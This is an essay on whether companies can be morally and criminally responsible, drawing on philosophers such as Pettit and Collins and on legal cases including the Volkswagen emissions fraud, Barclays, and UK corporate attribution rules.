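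The test gives a clear reason to reject the claim that a group and its members cannot both control the same act. When the equation holds, changing the citizens' preferences is the same as changing the country's, so the citizens and the country do not compete for control. Szigeti could reply that this is his dilemma again, because such a country has no influence beyond that of its citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that their definition captures everything philosophers mean by agency. The definition doesn't distinguish a company with a mind of its own from one that a single person runs. If Salomon chose rationally, his boot business would pass the test, and the agent in the simple model would be Salomon.

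## Can a company be to blame when its people are not?

Even if a company controls what it does, it may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. A thermostat controls the heating, but nobody holds a cold room against it. In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Philip Pettit lists what an agent needs in order to be "fit to be held responsible" for a choice:

- *A morally significant choice*: some of the options are right and others wrong, or some are better than others.
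- *Judgment*: the agent has the understanding and the evidence to tell which is which.
- *Control*: the agent can choose on the basis of that judgment.

Suppose the ferry line must choose between pumping oily waste into the sea and paying a port to take it. The choice is morally significant whoever makes it. Pettit thinks the company can also judge the options, because its members can vote on moral questions just as they vote on questions about profit. If the board resolves that polluting the sea is wrong, the company holds that judgment as it holds its policy on new routes. It controls the choice if its orders and supervisors make sure that staff act on the resolution. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues similarly in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?* that people who recognise moral reasons can design a procedure that responds to them.

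Pettit requires only that a firm be able to judge moral questions, not that its board vote on them, and many boards never do. A firm that considers only cost usually employs people who could have raised the moral question, so it is more like an adult who doesn't bother to think about what he is doing than a baby, who can't. Pettit exempts an agent from blame if it completely lacks judgment or control. He says an agent has an excuse if it has both but would have found it hard to use them on a particular occasion.

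### Responsibility gaps

Pettit's main argument for blaming companies rests on the excuses their members can have. Suppose the ferry line's waste contains a solvent that kills fish, and a laboratory report warning of this is in the purchasing department's files. Dan, who opens the valve, has never seen the report and reasonably believes the tank holds rinse water. Five of the six members of the operations committee voted to keep pumping, so no one of the five could have stopped it by switching sides. The fleet manager who signed the order had good reason to fear for his job if the ships fell behind schedule.

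Each of these people has some excuse: ignorance, inability to make a difference, or pressure. The ferry line seems to have none. It had the report, it could have cancelled the order, and nobody was threatening it. If we blame only individuals, we assign less blame than the wrong deserves. Pettit calls this shortfall "a deficit in the accounting books", and thinks we can make it up by blaming the company as well. He also worries that if companies could never be to blame, people could organise themselves to profit from a harm for which none of them was fully responsible.

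The excuses in this example are not equally good. A committee member who could not have changed the vote could still have spoken up, and most people would expect a manager to risk something to avoid poisoning the sea. Pettit can accept this, because his argument requires only that the members deserve less blame than the harm warrants. The claim that the ferry line knew about the solvent because the report was in its files is more doubtful. Individualists will say that having a report on file does not amount to knowing what it says, and that the fault lies with whoever failed to pass it on.

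The philosopher David Copp reverses the order of Pettit's argument. Pettit first argues that a company can be a moral agent, then uses the gap in individual blame to show that the company is to blame. Copp wants to persuade people who doubt that groups are agents at all, so he starts from the gap and concludes that there must be a group agent to blame.

Collins discusses a case that fits Copp's argument well. A committee of three must decide whether to give a lecturer, Mr Borderline, a permanent post, for which he must be good enough at teaching, research and service. As with the workers' pay cut, a majority finds that he meets each requirement, but all three members vote against giving him the post. Collins asks us to assume that this wrongs him. The committee could have avoided the wrong by discussing the requirements before voting, but its rules did not call for a discussion and its members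 had no power to change them. If they all judged the evidence reasonably and voted honestly, the committee seems to have wronged Borderline although no member did.

An individualist, who doubts that the committee is an agent, can easily reply that Borderline suffered bad luck under bad rules, and that if anyone is to blame, it is whoever wrote them. Copp's argument works only if we are more confident that someone now involved wronged Borderline than we are that committees can't do wrong, and the individualist won't be.

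### Must somebody be to blame?

Frank Hindriks, a philosopher who believes in corporate responsibility, thinks both versions of the argument fail. He argues that bad things happen without anyone doing wrong, so the lack of a guilty person needn't trouble us. Even if the members of a company all have excuses, that is no evidence against the company, which may have an excuse too. Words such as "gap" and "deficit" make it sound as if there must be enough blame to match the harm.

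He gives the example of a hospital in an unprecedented pandemic. Many of its doctors and nurses fall ill, the rest cannot cope, and patients go without treatment. Nobody on the staff is to blame. But the hospital is not to blame either, because nobody could reasonably have expected it to prepare for such a pandemic.

Praise gives us another reason to doubt that gaps in responsibility need filling. The philosopher Jessica Brown describes a charity that does good although its workers help for the wrong reasons, one of them to impress his girlfriend. The charity may deserve praise that its workers do not. To show this, we would have to look at the charity's own reasons for acting. We wouldn't argue that it must deserve praise because its workers deserve so little.

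Hindriks therefore says we must first establish that the company is a moral agent, that it did wrong and that it has no excuse. Blame then normally passes to the members who contributed, unless they have excuses of their own. If all of them do, the blame stays with the company, which he calls a distribution failure. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, each person's mistake was small, and the sloppy culture around them made it more forgivable. The company could not use that culture as an excuse, because it was to blame for the culture too.

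A person can sometimes point to a bad upbringing as an excuse, but a company can't use its culture in the same way. Managers can change a company's culture by setting new rules and checking that staff follow them, while a child has no such control over their upbringing. A better excuse for P&O would have been that nobody in the industry saw the danger, though the precautions on other lines' ships suggest that P&O could have seen it.

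Collins also holds, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, that organisations can deserve blame for their attitudes and character as well as their decisions. One of her main examples is the public inquiry into Australian banks that reported in 2019, which found that banks had charged fees to dead customers, forged signatures and lied to the people they advised. The inquiry condemned a culture of "dishonesty and greed" and held the corporations themselves culpable.

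Hindriks's version is sounder, but it starts from the premise that companies are moral agents. It therefore can't persuade people who doubt that premise, whom Copp hoped to convince.

Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, rejects the claim that members have excuses. He argues that they control the attitudes their group forms, and are responsible for what it does, because they can vote strategically to get the result they want. This fits Mr Borderline's committee, whose three members all got the result they wanted. It applies less well to Dan, whose excuse is that he didn't know what was in the tank. Control over a vote also isn't enough for blame if the voters made an honest and reasonable mistake.

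### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

Some people at Volkswagen plainly did wrong, so there was no gap of this kind. The case is useful for asking what we add by blaming the company too.

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States, the fraud began in 2006. Staff working on a new diesel engine realised that it could not both meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They had software written that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and, in later versions, the position of the steering wheel. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test and at reduced strength on the road. Lawyers call such software a defeat device. American regulators found that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

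Some engineers objected in 2006. According to the same statement, a supervisor heard about the device at a meeting that November, decided to go ahead and told those present not to get caught. In 2012 engineers told two other supervisors that the software was probably making parts fail, because it sometimes left cars in test mode on the road. The supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. *VW pleads guilty in emissions scandal; 6 employees indicted* (Biesecker, Krisher and Durbin) reports an allegation that at least 40 employees helped to destroy evidence.

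Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in Detroit to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*). It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and accepted an outside monitor, over a scheme to sell about 590,000 cars in the United States (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but prosecutors there imposed a €1 billion administrative fine in 2018. Volkswagen has paid a total of more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Euronews (2025).

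American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees on the day they announced the company's plea deal. Five were believed to be in Germany and the sixth had just been arrested in Miami, according to the South China Morning Post's *Six indicted as VW pleads guilty to US criminal charges* (2017). Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so most of the trials have taken place in German courts.

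| Defendant | Court and year | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang, engineer | Detroit, 2017 | 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine |
| Oliver Schmidt, former head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan | Detroit, 2017 | 7 years in prison, $400,000 fine |
| Rupert Stadler, former chief executive of Audi | Munich, 2023 | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and €1.1 million |
| Wolfgang Hatz, former Audi engine chief | Munich, 2023 | 2 years, suspended, and €400,000 |
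| An Audi engineer | Munich, 2023 | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and €50,000 |
| Jens Hadler, former head of diesel engine development | Braunschweig, 2025 | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Hanno Jelden, former head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| A former department head | Braunschweig, 2025 | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| A former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board | Braunschweig, 2025 | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

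Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since upheld the Munich convictions, according to Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Upholds Conviction of Ex-Audi Chief Stadler in Diesel Scandal*. The Braunschweig court gave its verdicts on 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, and the highest-ranking defendant received the lightest sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) puts the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion.

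Winterkorn was due to stand trial with those four, but the court separated his case because of his health. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that prosecutors alleged he knew about the software by May 2014, and that he denies any responsibility. In May 2025 it was unclear whether his trial would ever resume. He had agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million in 2021. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the shareholders' approval of that agreement might be void, because Volkswagen had not let them ask about his assets or Stadler's. It sent that part of the case back to a lower court (Bloomberg Law, *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO*, 2025).

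The Braunschweig verdicts are still under appeal. On 24 November 2026 the same court opened the fifth and last of its large diesel trials, against six former managers and employees. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reports that prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the device and failing in their duty to stop the company from making and selling more than nine million cars with it. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. German courts have not yet settled how many people knew about the fraud, more than eleven years after it came to light.

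### Who is the guilty company?

Volkswagen had about 600,000 employees in 2015. Even if several hundred knew about the emissions software, the rest did other work, such as fitting windscreens or serving lunch. Strudler asks who made up the Volkswagen that did wrong, and he thinks believers in corporate agency can't answer.

Strudler compares large companies to a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates force the crew to work, agree among themselves to sail south, and turn the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. He is willing to accept that the three pirates form a group agent. But the crew took no part in the decision and authorised nobody to make it, so he denies that they are part of that agent, any more than the prisoners in the brig are. Unlike the crew, Volkswagen's windscreen fitters chose their jobs, but managers hid the fraud from them, and they had no more say in it than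 the crew had in the ship's course.

If we say instead that the guilty company consists only of its managers, Strudler replies that blaming the company adds nothing once we have blamed the managers.

Pettit answers that employees commit themselves to stand behind what the company's authorised people say and do. Strudler finds this unrealistic. An electrician accepts orders about wiring, but she has no authority over which cars the company builds, so she can't give the company that authority, and she would be foolish to commit herself to crimes. Staying in a job doesn't amount to endorsing a wrong, even when the employee knows about it. Someone who works for an arms exporter may need the wages and spend her weekends protesting against its sales.

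The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes a "kernel" of people who make an organisation's rules, and favour following them, from a "penumbra" of people who go along with the rules for reasons such as pay. Strudler thinks this identifies managers and the engineers they recruited quite well. But it can't explain why the windscreen fitter belongs to the company and Gustav, the contractor who trims its trees, does not, since both follow its rules to get paid. A large company may also contain several such groups, such as one in accounting and another in research.

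Collins takes the opposite view of membership. She argues that members are material parts of an organisation, as the engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle. They are parts because they fill roles in a structure of jobs and reporting lines, whether or not they endorse the organisation's aims. On her view, the windscreen fitter at Volkswagen is therefore part of the company that cheated.

A fitter at Volkswagen is not a cheat just because she is part of a company that cheated. When I cover my face with my hands, my left foot is part of a person who has covered his face, but my foot hasn't covered anything. So Collins can agree with Strudler that the fitter did nothing to deceive regulators. Collins also explains what makes an act the organisation's. A soldier who does weapons training alone, off duty and with her own equipment, is not acting for her country, but she is if she trains because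 of her orders or with the army's resources. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software at work, on their managers' orders, for cars that the company sold, so on Collins's account their act was also Volkswagen's.

Strudler's objection is therefore strong against anyone who thinks blaming Volkswagen means blaming its workforce, but weaker against Collins, who separates belonging to a guilty company from being guilty. She has to accept some odd members, though, since the pirates' crew also seems to fill roles in a structure of command. The charge of redundancy is harder to judge. Blaming the managers of 2006 does not settle whether today's Volkswagen, under other managers, still owes anyone an apology or compensation. But we could explain such an obligation without supposing that the company carries any guilt, because it still has the money and the legal debts, as Salomon's company did.

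### Does blame require feeling?

People who blame someone usually want more than payment. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible involves feelings such as resentment, and that we expect guilt in return. If guilt has to be felt, and a company can't feel, perhaps no company can properly take blame.

In "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess accept that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt, but argue that a state that plays the same role is enough. Someone who feels guilt recognises that she did wrong, treats this as a reason to make amends and not to do it again, and gives it weight even when that means giving something up. They argue that a company can have such a state if its policies and procedures lead it to do these things.

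An apology written by a public relations firm is weak evidence that a company has a sense of guilt, and so is a fine it had to pay. It would be better evidence if Volkswagen had rewarded engineers for reporting problems and continued after the monitor left, when doing so cost sales and nobody outside was watching.

The legal philosopher Amy Sepinwall holds that a company is not a proper target of blame because it cannot feel emotion, however well its policies imitate remorse. On her view, even if Volkswagen admitted its wrong, compensated everyone and reformed itself completely, it still could not feel the remorse we expect from those we blame.

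The dispute depends on what blame is for. If it is a way of getting wrongdoers to acknowledge and repair what they did, the state that Björnsson and Hess describe is enough. But if blame implies that the wrongdoer ought to suffer, a company is a poor target for it. We sometimes blame people who seem unable to feel guilt, such as psychopaths, but this doesn't settle much about companies because philosophers disagree about whether we should.

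Collins thinks we don't have to choose, because organisations can literally feel guilt. When members feel guilty *as members*, their guilt belongs to the organisation they are part of. A Volkswagen engineer's guilt about the defeat device is therefore part of the company's guilt, but the engineer's guilt about an affair is not.

This preserves a role for feeling but leads to strange results. The people who feel worst about Volkswagen may be staff who had no part in the fraud, while a manager who ordered it may feel nothing. The company would then feel guilty mostly through its innocent members. The inference from the members' feelings to the company's also needs care, because a whole doesn't always share the properties of its parts. A company isn't hungry when its staff are, even if they are hungry because they worked through lunch on its orders.

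### Who inside shares the blame?

Blaming a company need not excuse the people in it. Pettit describes several ways individuals can share responsibility for what a group does. The designers, who set up its procedures, may be to blame for making a wrong likely. Members may be to blame for accepting what is done in their name when they could have spoken or voted against it. Those who carry out the act may be to blame because they could have refused. At Volkswagen, the same engineers often designed the scheme and carried it out, which partly explains why the courts were able to convict individuals.

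Collins finds these routes too narrow to cover ordinary members. The people who designed a company's rules may have left long ago, and an individual's contribution can be tiny. If a company has discriminated in hiring for years, each current recruiter may have done little harm. Yet people often feel implicated in what their organisation did, even in what it did before they joined. Collins asks whether that feeling could be right.

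She answers that when an organisation does wrong, its members have a duty to use their roles to disavow the wrong. When a member acts in her role, the organisation acts to some extent through her. So if she uses her role to condemn the wrong, the organisation has to that extent condemned it, and if she stays silent, it has to that extent failed to condemn it. That failure is a new wrong, which she helped to commit. The people who share in the wrong are therefore those who carried it out and the members who don't use their roles to disavow it.

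After September 2015, a windscreen fitter at Volkswagen could have met this duty by raising the fraud with her works council, which represents employees to managers. Before then she could hardly have had the duty, because she didn't know about the fraud. Complaining to her neighbours would not have been enough, since she would have been speaking only for herself.

Strudler's worker at the arms firm is a hard case. She protests in public but stays quiet at work because she can't afford to lose the job. On Collins's account she seems to be failing in her duty, although she may have a good excuse. It is also not clear that people feel implicated because they have done something wrong. People feel ashamed of their relatives too, and we don't usually conclude that they share the relatives' guilt. Collins allows that the feeling of being implicated might be mistaken.

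She also argues that members should bear the costs of an organisation's wrongs in proportion to how far each is implicated, not equally. A corporate fine doesn't divide the costs this way. If Volkswagen cuts bonuses to pay a fine for the fraud, the fitter who spoke up at her works council loses as much as the colleague who said nothing.

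## When does the law treat a person's act as the company's?

A criminal court, unlike a philosopher, has to decide whether a Volkswagen engineer's act was also Volkswagen's. It applies a rule about whose acts and thoughts count as the company's, a step lawyers call attribution. American and English judges chose very different rules. The British Parliament recently added another, which is broader than one and narrower than the other in most cases, but broader than both in some.

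### Whose knowledge counts, and for what purpose

In 1990 a group of investors tried to take over Euro-National Corporation, a cash-rich New Zealand company, and planned to pay for its shares with the company's own cash. They needed a short-term loan to buy the shares first. Two members of the group, Koo and Ng, were senior investment staff at Meridian, a fund manager in Hong Kong. They used money that Meridian managed to buy a 49% stake, without telling its managing director or board. Under New Zealand law, an investor that knew it had a substantial stake in a listed company had to disclose it. Meridian did not disclose the stake, and argued in court that it had not known about it.

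The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, decided the dispute against the company in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Disclosure rules exist so that the market learns quickly who is buying. If only the directors' knowledge counted, a company could avoid disclosure as long as its directors paid no attention to what their fund managers bought. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the decision, therefore counted the knowledge of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority, in this case Koo, whatever his rank.

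Hoffmann also said that, in general, courts should start with the company's constitution and company law, under which a board resolution, for example, counts as the company's decision. They should then apply the ordinary rules of agency and employment, which make any person or company responsible for the contracts their agents make and the wrongs their employees commit at work. These rules settle most disputes, but not those in which a law requires the defendant's own act or state of mind, as most criminal laws do.

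In such a case, a court might conclude that the law does not apply to companies at all, as in Hoffmann's example of an offence whose only penalty is community service. Or it might apply the law only when the board or all the shareholders approved the act. If neither answer fits the law's purpose, the court has to work out whose act, knowledge or state of mind the lawmakers meant to count as the company's.

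On this approach, a director's dishonesty can be the company's for one purpose and not for another. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), liquidators sued two directors and others on the company's behalf, alleging that the directors had used it for a tax fraud that ruined it. The defendants argued that the directors' dishonesty was also the company's, so the company was suing over its own crime. The UK Supreme Court refused to treat the dishonesty as the company's in a claim against the people who had harmed it. Someone the company had cheated could still have relied on the directors' dishonesty against it.

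Hoffmann wrote that there is no such thing as the company "as such", only the rules that apply to it. Peter French could accept all of Hoffmann's method and still believe that some companies are agents. But the method doesn't depend on that belief, so a court's finding that a company "knew" something is not evidence that the company has a mind.

### The American rule

In American and British civil law, employers are liable for the wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). In *New York Cent. R. R. v. United States (No. 1)* (1909), the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to apply the rule to crimes.

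The Elkins Act of 1903 banned railroads from secretly charging favoured customers less than the published rate. Fred Pomeroy, an assistant traffic manager at the New York Central, gave rebates on sugar sent from New York to Detroit. The trial court fined him $6,000 and the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the fine fell on innocent shareholders, and that neither they nor the board had authorised the rebates. Justice William Day replied that the company itself profits from such deals. He added that corporations by then handled most business, and that Congress would lose its only effective means of controlling them if the law held that they could not commit crimes.

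The Elkins Act expressly treated the acts of a railroad's officers and agents as the railroad's own, so the decision left open whether the same rule applied under laws without such wording. Lower federal courts have since applied it to federal crimes generally, including those that require intent. The prosecution must prove that an employee or other agent committed the crime within the scope of employment and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

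An act is within the scope of employment if it is the kind of thing the employee does for the company, even if nobody approved the particular act. The employee's rank does not matter. The employee must intend, at least partly, to benefit the company, but the company does not have to gain anything. A salesman who bribes a customer mainly to earn his own commission will usually meet this requirement, because he also wants the company to make the sale. But a company is not guilty if an employee steals from it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the intent requirement is an important part of the American case for holding a company responsible.

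A company cannot protect itself just by forbidding the crime. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a fund for attracting conventions to the city. This was an illegal boycott, and the manager had told him twice not to take part. A federal appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction. It reasoned that pressure for profit can lead staff to break the law whatever their instructions, and that general instructions are not enough if the company makes no serious effort to enforce them. This reasoning fits a company that issues orders for show, but American law gives no formal defence even to a company that tried to enforce its orders, which is harder to justify.

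### The English rule

In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Lord Diplock explained why English judges did not take the American route. Criminal law, he said, normally holds a person responsible only for his own crimes and does not attribute an agent's state of mind to his employer. English judges could therefore convict a company of a crime that requires a guilty mind only if they found someone whose mind counted as the company's own. This rule, the identification doctrine, ended the manslaughter prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

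The doctrine's main phrase, "directing mind and will", comes from a civil case, *Lennard's Carrying Company v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). A badly maintained ship had run aground and lost its cargo. By statute, the owner did not have to pay if the loss happened without its "actual fault or privity", which roughly means without its own fault or knowledge. Viscount Haldane reasoned that a company's own fault must be the fault of the person who is its directing mind and will, and he identified that person as Mr Lennard, who managed the ship. Lennard had not shown that he was free of fault, so the company had to pay. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London barristers' association, Hoffmann later explained that Haldane's words depended on their context. But by then judges had used the phrase as a general test for decades.

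In the *Tesco* case, the supermarket had advertised washing powder at a shilling off. One of its shops ran out of the cheaper packs, an assistant put full-price packs on the shelf, and the manager did not notice, so a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco was convicted of giving a misleading price, but the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 gave traders a defence if they could show that the offence was the fault of "another person" and that they had taken reasonable care. The House of Lords had to decide whether the shop's own manager was "another person".

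In Tesco v Nattrass, the House of Lords held that a shop manager was "another person", separate from the company. Lord Reid said that directors, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers "speak and act as the company", whereas their subordinates only carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. Someone can also act as the company if the board delegates part of its work to them with full discretion to act independently of its instructions. Tesco's board had not done this. Its shop managers had to obey orders passed down through regional and district supervisors.

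### The Barclays case

The prosecution of Barclays showed that a chief executive does not always count as a company's directing mind, although most lawyers had assumed otherwise.

During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays wanted to raise money without a government rescue. Its published documents said that Qatari investors would receive a 1.5% commission in the June fundraising. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes large frauds, alleged that the Qataris had demanded 3.25%, and that executives had paid the difference through a one-page agreement to buy £42 million of advisory services that the bank did not really want. It also alleged that a £280 million agreement served the same purpose that autumn, and that Barclays had unlawfully lent Qatar $3 billion to buy the bank's shares. In a recorded call, one executive proposed starting again with higher commissions for everyone, so that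 "none of us is going to jail".

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged Barclays and several of its executives, including the chief executive, John Varley. Mr Justice Jay dismissed the charges against the bank in May 2018, and Lord Justice Davis refused to let the SFO revive them that November in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). Both judges assumed that the SFO could prove its allegations, so the issue was whether the executives' dishonesty would have counted as the bank's.

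Davis held that a court has to ask whether the person had authority over the particular transaction, with full discretion to act independently of the board. The person's status in the company does not settle whether the act was the company's. Barclays's resolutions showed who had the power to decide.

| Decision | Who had the power | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the June fundraising | The board, which approved the 1.5% commission, and then its finance committee | The committee saw a draft of the first advisory agreement with no price in it |
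| Final terms of the autumn fundraising | The chairman and the chief executive, acting jointly | The chairman had no involvement in the £280 million agreement |
| The $3 billion loan | The group credit committee, on which none of the accused executives sat | The committee did not know the loan's alleged purpose |

Jay had also found that executives could commit the bank to deals of up to £150 million, but not to pay for services that did not exist. This is a weak reason for the result, since hardly any company authorises its staff to commit fraud. Davis accepted that a lack of authority to break the law is not necessarily a defence for the company. The resolutions are a better reason. Varley and his colleagues could negotiate with Qatar but needed other people's agreement, and on the SFO's own case they had deceived those people.

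Nobody doubted that the bank's own documents contained the false statements. The SFO's case was difficult because most of the directors who approved the statements believed them, and the executives who allegedly knew they were false could not approve them alone. French would probably have reached a similar result, because he too would have looked for the posts and procedures that turn people's acts into a company's decision, and the executives had avoided those procedures.

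The last three executives on trial had been acquitted by 28 February 2020, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. So no court found that anyone at Barclays had committed the alleged fraud.

Davis followed earlier criminal appeals in which judges kept to the *Tesco* rule unless the wording and purpose of a particular statute called for something broader. This limits prosecutors' use of Hoffmann's approach in *Meridian*, under which a court could ask whose dishonesty Parliament meant to count when it made fraud a crime. Davis saw some force in the complaint that the *Tesco* rule makes large companies with devolved management harder to convict, but he said in its favour that it gives a degree of certainty. His own decision surprised many lawyers, which suggests that the rule gave less certainty than he thought.

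### Canada's variant

Canadian judges started from the English rule but extended it further down the company. *Canadian Dredge & Dock* (1985) concerned companies that had rigged bids for dredging contracts. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a company can have several directing minds, including managers it has put in charge of an area of its business. The company may be guilty even if it had forbidden the crime, but not if the manager acted wholly against its interests and the company gained nothing.

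Parliament has since written a similar rule into Canada's Criminal Code. It covers "senior officers", who include people responsible for managing an important aspect of an organisation's activities. The officer must intend, at least in part, to benefit the organisation. A company can also be guilty if a senior officer knows that someone else in the company is committing a crime and does not take all reasonable steps to stop them.

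### The British reform

After *Barclays*, the government asked the Law Commission to review the English rule. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability*, which summarises its 2022 proposals, explains that a small business can be much easier to convict than a large one where many people share in decisions. One proposal was to attribute a crime to the company if a member of its senior management had committed it, consented to it or connived in it. A variant would always have counted the chief executive and chief financial officer as senior management, and so would have included Varley.

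Parliament first adopted a version of this for economic crimes. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty if a senior manager committed a listed crime, such as fraud, bribery or money laundering, while acting "within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". The section took effect on 26 December 2023.

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026. Its wording, as quoted by the law firm Watson Farley & Williams, is almost the same, but it covers any offence under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. Section 196 still applies to listed crimes committed while it was in force. The identification doctrine also remains a separate way to convict a company.

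A senior manager, under both Acts, is an individual who plays a significant role in one of two activities:

- deciding how to manage or organise the organisation's activities, or a substantial part of them
- doing that managing or organising in practice

The definition depends on what a person does. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) reports that the government's explanatory notes do not treat job title, pay, qualifications or a seat on the board as decisive. The notes give strategic compliance roles and significant posts in human resources as examples. Slaughter and May think the definition could include regional managers and heads of divisions, depending on how the company works. The definition would not usually include a junior employee who gives investigators facts about a technical process, according to Clifford Chance's *Further changes to corporate criminal liability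 in the UK* (2026).

Neither Act defines "actual or apparent authority", which comes from the civil law of agency. Actual authority is the power that a company gives someone, expressly or by appointing them to a post that carries it. Apparent authority is the power that outsiders can reasonably think a person has because of how the company presents that person. If a bank gives a manager the title "head of lending" but privately forbids her to approve loans above £1 million, a borrower who does not know about the limit may rely on her approval of a larger loan.

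The company need not have authorised the crime itself. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the act only has to be of a type the manager was generally authorised to do, or that someone in the post would ordinarily do. The explanatory notes give the straightforward example of a finance chief who commits fraud by lying about the company's accounts.

Other examples are much harder. 25 Bedford Row's *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, a critique by a set of barristers, imagines a senior manager who drives dangerously to avoid missing a client meeting, and a doctor who runs a private practice and sexually assaults patients under cover of medical examinations. The doctor had authority to examine the patients, so the practice would be guilty of sexual assault, but it would not be if a junior doctor had done the same. The Law Commission had thought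 the condition about authority unnecessary, and the courts have yet to decide how far it extends.

### No defence, and no cases yet

Neither the 2023 rule nor the 2026 rule gives a company a defence for having had good procedures, though the failure-to-prevent offences that Parliament has created alongside them do. Prosecutors also do not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a company could in theory be guilty of fraud because a senior manager stole its money. Tom McNeill, in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, reports that several commentators find this unfair or even absurd.

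Under section 250, if none of the conduct took place in the United Kingdom, the company is guilty only if it would have been guilty had it done the same things itself in the same place.

In practice, whether a company is prosecuted depends on prosecutors' discretion. Prosecutors need enough evidence and must consider whether a case is in the public interest. They could decide that it is not if a manager deceived a well-run company. They can offer a company a deferred prosecution agreement, like GM's in the United States, mainly for economic crimes, and Parliament did not extend the list of eligible crimes when it passed section 250. For most other crimes, they must prosecute the company or do nothing.

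Prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 rule by May 2026, according to Slaughter and May, and Red Lion Chambers still knew of none in July. The Crown Prosecution Service and the SFO updated their joint guidance on corporate prosecutions after the 2023 reform (K&L Gates, *UK CPS and SFO issue updated corporate prosecution guidance*). The updated guidance is dated 18 August 2025, ten months before section 250 took effect (Comsure, *CPS SFO issues an updated joint Corporate Prosecutions Guidance* (2025)). At a Red Lion Chambers event in July 2026, an SFO speaker agreed that agencies would probably keep to their traditional fields, and the barristers there did not expect a large wave of prosecutions.

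### One manager under three rules

Suppose the ferry line has 40 ships in four regions. Nadia manages the ten ships of the northern region and reports to the operations director. In July 2026 she signs records of lifeboat inspections that never took place, so that her ships can sail on time instead of staying in port to be inspected. The staff handbook forbids falsifying records, and the directors don't know she has done it. Assume that knowingly making a false safety record is a crime in both the United States and Britain, and that the ferry line is on trial for it.

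Under the American rule, the ferry line is guilty despite its handbook, because signing inspection records is part of Nadia's job and she did it to keep the company's ships running.

Under the English identification doctrine, the company is not guilty. Nadia takes orders from the operations director, so she is in the kind of chain of command Lord Reid described. The Court of Appeal decided a very similar case, *R v St Regis Paper* (2011), in the same way. A technical manager at one of St Regis's paper mills had falsified pollution records, and the court refused to treat his state of mind as the company's.

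Under section 250 the ferry line is probably guilty. Nadia runs a quarter of the fleet, which looks like a substantial part of the business, and signing inspection records is the type of act her post involves. If she had signed them in May 2026, the ferry line would probably have escaped liability, because section 196 covered false safety records only if they also amounted to a listed crime such as fraud.

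Small changes to the story change the results.

| Who falsifies the records, and why | American rule | Identification doctrine | Section 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, to keep the ships sailing | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| An officer on one ship, to keep it sailing | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Nadia, to hide that she has stolen the lifeboats' equipment | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
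| A managing director with full power over safety, to keep the ships sailing | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Canada's Criminal Code would probably give the same result as the American rule both if Nadia was trying to keep the ships sailing and if she was hiding a theft. The results would differ for the ship's officer, unless somebody senior knew what he was doing.

If Nadia steals from the ferry line and commits another crime to cover it up, section 250 makes the company guilty of the second crime, though it was the victim of the first. A court might avoid this odd result by finding that she had stopped acting within her authority, but the text does not require it to. The section can also be too narrow, because it makes the company guilty when Nadia signs a false record but not when the ship's officer makes one, though his is just as dangerous to passengers.

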